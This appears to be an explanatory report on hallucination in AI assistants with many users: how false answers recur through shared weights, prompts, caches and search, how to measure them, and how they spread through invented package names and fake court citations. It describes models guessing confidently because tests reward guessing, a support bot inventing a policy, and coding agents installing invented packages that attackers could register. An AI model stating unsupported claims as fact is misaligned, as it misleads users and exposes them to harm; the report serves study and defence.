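# Hallucination in AI assistants with many users: how false answers recur, spread and can be detected

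## What counts as a hallucination in a deployed assistant?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI model presents as fact. The term mostly refers to errors by large language models, which write text piece by piece and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Examples include an invented court ruling, a wrong birthday and a refund rule that the company never had. In the 2000s, computer vision researchers used the word for adding detail to an image. Machine-translation researchers used it for output unrelated to the source text, and newspapers adopted it after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Several computer scientists dislike the word because it suggests a mind that perceives things, but it remains in common use.

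OpenAI counts about 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but that is a monthly count, as Rijo notes in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If one ChatGPT user in 100,000 asks the same question in a given week, 12,000 people get their answer from one system, and a false statement might reach just one of them or nearly all.

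### False about the world, or unsupported by the documents

In this invented example, an electronics shop runs an assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she can pack her power bank in a checked suitcase, and the assistant says yes. Air-safety rules require power banks to travel in the cabin, so the answer is false about the world, regardless of which documents the shop gave the assistant.

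Another customer asks how long he has to return a pair of headphones. The shop has given the assistant its returns policy, which allows 14 days, but the assistant answers 30. The policy alone is enough to find the fault, because it doesn't support the answer. Support from documents or tool results is usually called grounding.

A statement can fail one of these tests and pass the other. Suppose the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last week and forgot to update the policy page. An answer of 30 days is now wrong but grounded, so software that compares answers with the policy page will pass it. The same software will flag an answer of 14 days, which is correct but has no support in the assistant's documents.

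Published definitions of hallucination vary in breadth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a research survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), also includes content that contradicts itself or has no reliable grounding. The broader definition suits a deployed assistant better because a shop, for example, wants answers that follow from its own policy, not ones that merely turn out to be true. However, hallucination rates measured under the two definitions aren't directly comparable.

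Some theoretical work defines hallucination without reference to truth. In a framework that the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proposed in 2024, a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that a model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Some of those statements will be true. A theorem in this framework may therefore be more about novelty than falsehood, and anyone applying it to a chatbot should check which.

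### One question on its way through the assistant

A deployed assistant is a language model in public or customer use, together with its instructions, search, tools, memory and filters. A session is one conversation between one user and the assistant. The earlier example of the man with the headphones shows what each part contributes. He opens a session and types, "Can I still return these?"

Before his question reaches the model, software puts other text in front of it, including system instructions that the shop wrote and that open every session. The shop might use them to tell the model to keep answers short and rely on the policy documents. If an employee typed an old return period into these instructions, every customer's session now starts with that mistake.

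Memory may come next, in products that have it. It consists of notes from this customer's earlier conversations, such as which headphones he bought. These notes outlast the session but belong to one user. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, learn their owner's preferences and remember past conversations and decisions, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026). Users can also write their own rules for what a dot may do.

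Software may then turn the question into a search query, run it against the shop's documents or the open web, and add the best-matching passages to the model's input. All customers share the document collection, but the passages retrieved depend on how the question is worded. "Return these" probably fetches the returns policy, while "send back a broken pair" might fetch the warranty page and lead to a different answer.

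The model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, software draws one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. After "You can return them within", the probabilities might be 60% for "14" and 35% for "30", with the rest spread over other tokens. The model computes these using its weights, the billions of numbers that training fixed, which are the same in every session with that model. But the software draws anew for each answer, so two customers can send the model exactly the same text and get different return periods. With these made-up probabilities, about 35 customers in 100 would get "30".

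Even the model can vary within one product. Dots route different tasks to different models, some of which need less computing power than OpenAI's top model, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

Tools are programs that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. Here, the model gets the date of purchase from the shop's order system and works out whether the return period has run out. Every customer's assistant uses the same order system, but the record it returns here applies only to this customer. Dots have more powerful tools. Forlini describes how they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. With tools like those, a false statement can end up in an email or lead to a purchase.

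Filters check an answer before it appears on the screen, or an action before it happens, but they don't necessarily look for falsehoods. Forlini reported that Dots ask their owner before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software. This approval step guards against damaging actions, but it would not catch an answer that gave the wrong return period.

| Part of the assistant | What it contributes to the headphones answer | Who shares it |
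|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The shop's standing brief | All users |
| Memory | Which headphones he bought | One user, across sessions |
| Conversation so far | His question, in his wording | One session |
| Documents and search | The returns policy | All users, though wording affects which passages come back |
| Model weights | Probabilities for the next token | All users of that model |
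| Draw of tokens | The actual words | One answer |
| Tools | His date of purchase | The program serves all users; the record belongs to one |
| Filters | The last check | All users |

### Why models state falsehoods

Suppose the policy page is correct and the search finds it. Why would the wrong number, "30", still have a 35% chance?

OpenAI gives an answer in two parts, and the first concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears at most once in the training text, nothing else there helps to predict it. The model still learns that a date belongs in that place and produces a plausible one. The text also has no labels that mark statements as true or false. *Why Language Models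 Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, shows that cleaner data would not prevent such errors, because the training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of their own, and got three different titles, all wrong. They asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates. A checker can at least notice when answers change like this. Other wrong answers have the same meaning every time (self-consistent errors), and these will matter much more once many people ask the same question.

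Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average. Abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. For a guess at someone's birthday, *p* is 1 in 365. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about three points and produces about 997 falsehoods, yet it ranks above a model that always abstains. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

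If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty is one point, or more than 75% if it is three. OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to use scoring like this, because one good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing.

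Its example uses SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and two now outdated models. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini two points ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on about 54% of the questions it answered, compared with 76% for o4-mini. The comparison shows how much a ranking can hide, but it doesn't show that the scoring of tests caused the difference, because the two models surely differ in more than their willingness to abstain.

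*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the explanation to models that reason at length and to models that search. OpenAI also concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, even though some questions can never be answered. That seems right where the model's own probabilities reflect the uncertainty. Abstaining helps much less with a popular misconception that fills the training text, or with the shop's outdated policy page, because an assistant that has "30 days" in the document in front of it has no reason to abstain.

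### Counting the errors

An answer about returning headphones might contain several factual claims: that the return period is 14 days, that it runs from delivery, and that the customer needs a receipt. The claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are false. The response-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one false claim, and it can be far higher for the same assistant.

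An assistant's response-level error rate can rise simply because it writes longer answers, even if the share of claims that are false stays the same. Suppose 1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, meaning that one false claim makes another no more likely. The chance that all claims in a ten-claim answer are true is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so about 9.6% of such answers contain an error. With thirty claims per answer, about 26% do.

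Errors are often not independent. If the assistant mistakes a pair of headphones for another model, half the answer may be wrong. Consider a case where each answer makes ten claims and 1% of all claims are false. If the false claims always occur ten to an answer, only 1% of answers contain an error. If no answer has more than one false claim, 10% do. A published rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain an error, and how long the answers were.

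Neither rate shows whether the same error recurs. Over a million ten-claim answers, a response-level rate of 9.6% means about 96,000 answers with an error. Those answers could contain 96,000 different mistakes, each seen by one person, or a single mistake, in the same or different words, seen by 96,000 people. The second case is a recurring error, which is a different problem for the operator.

### Scoring a detector

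A detector is any automatic method that scores an answer, or part of one, for how likely it is to be false. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags whatever scores above it. Suppose 96 of 1,000 answers are false, and the detector flags 72 of those along with 45 of the 904 true ones. Its recall, the share of false answers it catches, is 72 out of 96, or 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of true answers it wrongly flags, is 45 out of 904, or about 5%. Lowering the threshold catches more false answers but also wrongly flags more true ones.

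Both numbers change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't. It is the probability that a detector gives a random false answer a higher suspicion score than a random true one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, if two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one false and one true answer. The false answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

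AUROC counts each test answer once, however many people received it. If a test has 100 false answers, and a detector scores 99 of them above every true answer and the last one below every true answer, the detector's AUROC is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But if the last one went to 12,000 people and each of the others went to one person, the detector misses at least 12,000 of the 12,099 false answers people received, at any threshold that flags no true answers.

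## Why do many users get the same false answer on the same day?

The electronics shop's assistant uses the same model weights for every customer, and these set how likely each false answer to a question is. In the earlier example, "30 days" had a probability of 35%. For many questions, the probabilities are far more lopsided. Any particular false answer about the capital of France has a probability close to 0. For some other questions, one false answer has a probability close to 1, so nearly everyone who asks gets it.

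Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this kind of mistake a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, every time it is asked the same question. To find these errors, they first had each model give its greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token. When that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more with some randomness and used software to test whether the answers implied each other, and so had the same meaning. If all 16 matched, they classed the error as self-consistent. The three different birthdays that a chatbot gave for Adam Kalai would count as an inconsistent error.

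A self-consistent error may not reach every user. If 95% of a model's answers to a question contain the same falsehood, there is about a 46% chance (0.95^15) that 15 random answers will all contain it, so an error that misses one user in 20 can easily pass the test. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower settings favor the most likely tokens more. An assistant that runs at 1 would therefore give somewhat more varied answers than this test suggests.

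The test covered nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. On science and trivia questions, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. If the trend holds, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve, and detectors that look for disagreement between samples will miss them.

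### The same error rate with scattered or clustered errors

Suppose 1,000 users each ask the same 1,000 questions on one day. The assistant gives a million answers, and on average 1% of them are wrong.

If errors are independent, each of the 1,000,000 answers has its own 1% chance of being wrong. The number of wrong answers then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 and a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. The total will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. Each question gets about ten wrong answers, which may all differ.

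Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of being one that the assistant always answers wrongly, with the same falsehood. The number of bad questions has a mean of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and a variance of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, so its standard deviation is about 3.15. Each bad question produces 1,000 wrong answers, so the expected total is still 10,000, but the standard deviation is about 3,150. On average, ten falsehoods reach 1,000 people each, and the other 990 questions produce no wrong answers.

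The larger standard deviation means that nobody can tell from the 1% rate alone whether a particular set of questions contains six bad ones or fourteen. The total still changes little from day to day, because with the same weights and the same questions, a set with ten bad questions today will have the same ten tomorrow.

Real assistants lie between these extremes. Let *m* users ask each question, and let the probability of a wrong answer vary between questions with mean *p* and variance *σ*². The number of wrong answers to one question then has variance *mp*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1)*σ*². Independent errors would produce the first term, and differences between questions add the second. Dividing the sum by the first term gives 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* = *σ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the correlation between two users' errors on the same question. Independent errors have *ρ* = 0, and fully clustered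 ones have *ρ* = 1. When 1,000 people ask each question, even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 11, which raises the standard deviation of the total from 100 to about 330. A correlation too small to notice in a test with a few users can therefore greatly increase the variance in a product with millions.

Unequal popularity makes the clustered case worse. If one question accounts for 100,000 of the million answers and the other 999 share the rest evenly, the expected number of false answers is still 10,000. But the total is around 9,000 in the 99% of cases where the assistant answers the popular question correctly, and around 109,000 in the 1% where it doesn't.

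### Invented software packages

To find out how far real errors cluster, researchers need many answers that they can check easily. Names of software packages are useful because they are easier to check than most claims about history or medicine. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PackMonitor* that each registry is a finite list, so a name is either on it or not.

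Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models that are now well out of date. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

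This split is strong evidence that the probability of a given falsehood differs greatly between questions. More than four in five invented names returned either all ten times or never. If every name had the same chance of returning, that chance would have to be about one half to fit the overall results. Only about one name in 1,000 would then return all ten times, and about one in 1,000 would never return.

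The rerun test used only prompts that had already gone wrong, so it gives little indication of how many questions in general repeatedly get the same false answer. It is more useful to an operator who has just heard about one invented package and wants to know whether other users are getting it too. With these older models, either nearly all users who sent the same prompt would get it or hardly any would, with few cases in between.

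*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the main part of the study on five newer models. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and a November version replaced all its numbers. Churilov gave each model the original study's 39,969 programming prompts, collected one answer per prompt in April 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. A name counted as missing only if two separate lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Packages that someone registered after the model had named them still counted as invented.

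| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The middle column gives a claim-level rate and the right-hand column a response-level rate. The response-level rate is lower because its total includes answers that name no package. GPT-5.4-mini, which Churilov ran with minimal reasoning to save money, declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. This is why it has the highest claim-level rate but the lowest response-level rate.

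All five models invented the same 104 package names. Earlier versions of the paper gave 127 names and rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because they used outdated package lists and partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. The name a Python program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it, and 26 of the 127 names came only from correct code.

The new counts total 6,363 mentions of 2,282 different invented names. The 104 shared names are less than 5% of the names but account for 42% of the mentions, or about 26 mentions each, compared with fewer than two for each of the others. Part of this gap is automatic, since a name needs at least five mentions to be on the shared list. The counts still show that one falsehood can turn up in answers to many different prompts. Because Churilov took only one answer per prompt, the replication can't show whether newer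 models also repeat an invented name when someone sends the same prompt again.

### Stronger models can repeat themselves more

Tests suggest that leading models often repeat the same wrong answer, at least on exam questions. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), these models gave the same answer in all five attempts on 89% to 95% of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. When they chose a wrong answer, they typically chose it all five times. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% to 45% of the questions.

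Users word their questions differently, so an error that depends on one exact prompt would reach few of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some evidence that errors can persist across different wordings. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are now outdated. On 28% of the graduate-level science questions, the largest model was confidently wrong for every participant who tried, meaning that at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were right. However, usually only two or three participants had tried each of these questions with that model. The questions were also multiple choice, and when Ding shuffled the options, some of the agreement turned out to depend on their order.

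A separate experiment, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), isolates the effect of reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. It used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights, and drew eight answers per problem each way. It measures how often two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem match. For example, if five of the eight answers are wrong, and three are 12 and two are 15, there are ten pairs of wrong answers. Three pairs match on 12 and one on 15, so the score is 4/10, or 0.4.

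Reasoning raised this score in all ten comparisons (five tests with each of the two models). On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's score rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models were also right more often with reasoning, which could have distorted the comparison by leaving only the hardest problems. But the effect remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

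Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models got right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. For an assistant with many users, this would mean fewer false answers overall, but more users would get each one that remained. The evidence comes from two fairly small models on mathematics and multiple-choice tests, so it may not apply to everyday factual questions.

### Shared causes outside the weights

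A model that would answer correctly on its own can give thousands of people the same false answer if something else in the assistant is wrong.

System instructions have the widest reach because they open every session. If an employee of the electronics shop types the old return period into them, the share of answers that give "30" might rise from 35% to nearly 100%. Customers can't avoid the error by rewording the question, because the instruction is still there. The mistake will also affect answers about gifts and exchanges, which the employee may not have had in mind.

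A wrong page affects only the customers whose questions lead to it. "Can I return these?" and "Is it too late to send my headphones back?" share few words, but a search probably ranks the returns policy first for both. If the policy is out of date, both customers get the old return period. Random sampling of tokens adds little variety here, since a model will usually copy a number from the page it is given.

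Some assistants reuse old answers from a store called a semantic cache instead of writing new ones. *MemBoost* (2026) describes how a semantic cache works. Software converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it with the answer. When a new question arrives, the software compares its embedding with the stored ones. If one is close enough, the user gets the stored answer and the model doesn't run, which saves money and time. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft deploy semantic caches across customers, according to *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026).

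A cache can turn a scattered error into a clustered one. Without a cache, about 35% of the shop's customers get the false answer "30 days". If the software caches the first customer's answer, it gives that answer to everyone who asks something similar until it deletes the entry. There is then a 35% chance that they all get the false answer and a 65% chance that none of them do. As in the example with a million answers, the expected number of false answers is the same with or without the cache.

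A stored answer can also be right for one question and wrong for a similar one. "Can I return headphones?" and "Can I return headphones I've opened?" have similar embeddings, but the shop may treat them differently. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) includes a deliberately harsh test with 10,000 distinct artificial prompts about buying items. Every answer that GPTCache, an existing cache, reused was wrong. The paper's own cache stores small programs that adapt the answer to the details of each prompt. It answered more than 97% of the simplest prompts without calling the model, and about 2% of those answers were wrong.

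Operators can limit such errors by giving a cache an error budget, meaning a maximum share of wrong answers. The cache in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) ranks incoming questions by risk and reuses answers for the safest ones first, as long as the estimated error rate stays within the budget. It reused 40% more answers than an earlier cache that learns a separate rule for each stored answer. But the budget limits only the overall share of errors, so a cache could stay within a 1% budget and still give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks one popular question.

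A model update changes the probabilities for every question at once. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example answered ten questions falsely, and a new version corrects five of those answers but gets three other questions wrong. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.8% because eight questions now have false answers, but all 1,000 users will get three falsehoods that nobody got the day before. Churilov's data suggest that such swaps are plausible. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company, but only 17.6% of the names that at least one of them invented came from both. This evidence is indirect because these are two models of different sizes rather than an old and a new version.

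A surge of similar questions increases the number of people who get the same false answer, even though the probability of that answer stays the same. Suppose 20 customers a day normally ask the shop about late deliveries, and the assistant gives 90% of them, or 18 people, the same false answer. If a courier strike brings 5,000 such questions in one day, 4,500 people get it. Good sources are also scarce during news events and outages, because the event is too recent for the training text and a search may return the same hasty early report for everyone. If the assistant has a cache, an answer from the first few minutes, when the facts are still unclear, may go to everyone who asks later. In 2025, a support bot at the coding-tool company Cursor blamed unexpected logouts on a policy that did not exist, while many users were asking about them.

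### Do different companies' assistants make the same mistakes?

Someone who doubts an answer can ask another company's assistant the same question. This exposes an error only if the second assistant doesn't repeat it. Published figures on how often models share errors range from about a tenth to well over half.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.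 Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

These results are compatible because the two studies use different denominators. For example, one model might make self-consistent errors on 100 questions. A second model answers 60 of them correctly and 40 wrongly. It gives the first model's wrong answer on 24 of those 40, but does so every time on only 10. Kim and colleagues would report that the models agree on 24 of 40 shared failures, or 60%. Tan and colleagues would report that they share 10 of 100 errors, or 10%.

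Answer format also affects how often wrong answers match. Two models that both miss a question with four options have only three wrong answers available, whereas an invented date could be any of hundreds. Even within one model, Althoubi found that two wrong answers matched 59% to 77% of the time on multiple-choice tests, but only 10% to 26% of the time on competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A rough correction is to subtract the agreement expected from random choice and divide by the largest difference possible. This lowers the rate from 60% to 40% on Helm and from 42% to 34% on HuggingFace, which removes most of the gap between the leaderboards.

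Some studies count models as sharing an error when they fail on the same question, even if their wrong answers differ. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual questions, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had a 61.6% overlap by this measure, while GPT-5 overlapped with most other models by less than 35%. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a coding tool that hands a prompt to a larger model when a smaller one keeps recommending suspect packages. Both models came from the Llama family, and the larger one also failed on about 84% of the prompts it received. But it may have suggested different packages, and many of the prompts were deliberate traps. These figures help a developer choose a backup model, but they are weak evidence of whether two assistants would tell a user the same false thing.

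How common shared falsehoods appear also depends on whether a study counts the falsehoods or the people who receive them. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented package names were each produced by only one of their 16 models, so sharing looks rare. In Churilov's replication, the names that all five models invented were similarly few, but they made up 42% of all mentions of invented names. A programmer who receives an invented name is therefore much more likely to get a widely shared one than a count of names suggests.

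Models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of the questions (0.75² + 0.25²). Now suppose that half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 55% chance. Each model still gets 75% right overall, but the expected agreement rises to 70.5%, even though neither model has influenced the other.

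Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. The researchers used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, then measured how much agreement remained after accounting for both. Most of the apparent correlations between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

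That could mean that models make mistakes independently once question difficulty is accounted for. But the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them nearly vanished, and it returned as they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that the Helm data can't show whether the mistakes are independent. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, models form clusters that seem to match who built them, and Jo and colleagues take this as evidence that some errors are truly shared.

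Shared training text can make a question hard for every model at once. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyze a simple case in which several models learn from the same sample. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact. A random sample of a million documents has about a 37% chance of missing it, and every model trained on that sample then lacks the fact, however differently the companies train. With three million documents, the chance falls to about 5%. Their theory concerns yes-or-no decisions, where all models that are wrong give the same answer, whereas chatbots that have never seen someone's birthday might each make up a different date.

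When models produce the same specific falsehood, there is probably a common cause. Churilov suggests that shared false package names may come from tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name, or from naming patterns that models extend too far. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Web search could be another common cause, because assistants with different weights may retrieve the same wrong page.

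The value of a second assistant as a check depends on how often it repeats the first one's false answers, whether the cause is shared data or a hard question. The 9.6% from Tan and colleagues is the closest measure of this rate, but it describes one pair of older models and leaves out cases in which the second model repeats the error only some of the time. The rate for current assistants could well be higher, since Kim and colleagues found more agreement among more accurate models. If the first assistant gives 50 false answers and the second repeats 10% of them, checking with the second exposes 45. If it repeats 60%, checking exposes only 20 and leaves the user more confident in the other 30.

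## How does a false answer spread beyond the conversation?

A false answer recurs when the assistant gives it again, and it spreads when a person, a web page or a program passes it on. Suppose the electronics shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that the shop takes headphones back for 30 days, and the customer posts this on a forum. If the shop corrects its assistant that evening, the assistant stops giving the wrong number, but the post stays up, and readers and other companies' assistants can still pick up the error from it.

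When many users get the same false answer, it can spread from many places. Suppose 12,000 people get it and 1% of them publish it, which makes 120 copies. If each copy leads to *R* more on average, and *R* is below 1, the total will eventually reach 120/(1 − *R*), which is 240 when *R* is 0.5 and 1,200 when it is 0.9. If each person had received a different falsehood, the same amount of copying would produce just as many false posts, but few of them would agree. Someone who looks up the recurring error finds many pages that repeat it, and may mistake them for independent confirmation.

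### Code: a package name in 237 repositories

The spread of one invented package name was unusually easy to trace. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen reports that he registered the name react-codeshift on npm on January 14, 2026. Nobody had ever published a package with that name, yet 237 repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub already contained instructions to install it.

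Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to a single change to one repository on October 17, 2025, which added 47 "skills" written by a language model. A skill is a file of instructions, mostly in plain language, for how a coding agent should do a certain kind of task. At least two of the 47 included instructions to run react-codeshift. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and nobody seems to have reviewed the files.

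Other programmers then copied the instructions. About 100 of the 237 repositories are forks (complete copies of someone else's repository) with the file still in its original place. One person put it into more than 30 repositories of their own. Someone translated the instructions into Japanese, and someone else switched to a different installation program but kept the invented name. All 237 repositories go back to the same change, so the name spread by copying. The 104 package names in Churilov's study recurred instead, because five models produced each of them separately.

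Most of the copies probably had little effect. A fork includes every file in the original, even those its new owner never opens, and Eriksen found no major projects among the 237. The package got about 74 downloads on the day he registered the name, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. He says a newly registered name usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from security scanners and services that copy the whole registry, and then none. He therefore attributes the 12 later downloads to agents following the copied skills. That is plausible, although no one can tell from a download count whether an agent or a person made the request. Twelve downloads are few for 237 repositories, but they suggest that some of the instructions were still in use three months after a model wrote them.

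Eriksen published a harmless placeholder, but an attacker who registered the name first could have published a program that steals passwords. The installation software asks for approval, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to give it. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the researcher Alon Hertz, who similarly says that agents treat software companies' documentation as true and that the people who supervise them don't question it either.

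An invented name can recur across conversations and also spread outside them. In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a software package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name, and it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?*. Alibaba had copied the invented name into the public instructions for one of its projects. Some of the downloads may therefore have come from people who never asked a chatbot, and a better model would not have helped them.

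Durnas describes a malicious package, named much like a real tool, that was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Those downloads might come from assistants that still recommend it, web pages that nobody has updated, or other software that depends on it, and there is no way to tell which from the download count alone.

### Documents: citations to things that don't exist

False answers reach the courts when lawyers or litigants cite rulings that a model invented. The judge and the other side then look for a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations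 in legal filings* (2026).

According to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026), the database generally includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. The database therefore misses fake citations that nobody checked, so the number of cases in it depends on how carefully courts look as well as on how often models invent rulings.

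The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases overall. But some of the decline could reflect late discovery. The four figures total 1,390, while the database has grown by about 1,620 since the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, more than 200 older decisions entered it late, and some decisions from recent months are probably still missing. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision in November may concern an answer a chatbot gave in the spring.

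Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Among the American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 from such people and 587 that involved lawyers. Only 117 of those 587 entries name the AI tool, which makes it hard to trace an invented ruling to a particular model or to tell whether a model gave the same ruling to several people.

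Some people who pass on an invented case may not have meant to use AI. According to a Guardian story quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and the reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. An AI answer shown among ordinary search results can reach people who would have been more careful with a chatbot.

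Removing a fake citation doesn't necessarily remove the error. In the American case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a revised filing omitted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court held in December 2025 that this did not correct the error. Software that looks up every citation finds nothing wrong after such an edit, although the claims still have no basis.

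An invented source does more damage in a document that others rely on. South Africa withdrew a national policy on AI because it contained fake citations. Techdirt, a technology news site that covered the case, notes that such citations have appeared even in judges' decisions, which lawyers can then cite as authority. Newspapers can also spread false quotations. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a correction from a newspaper that had presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him.

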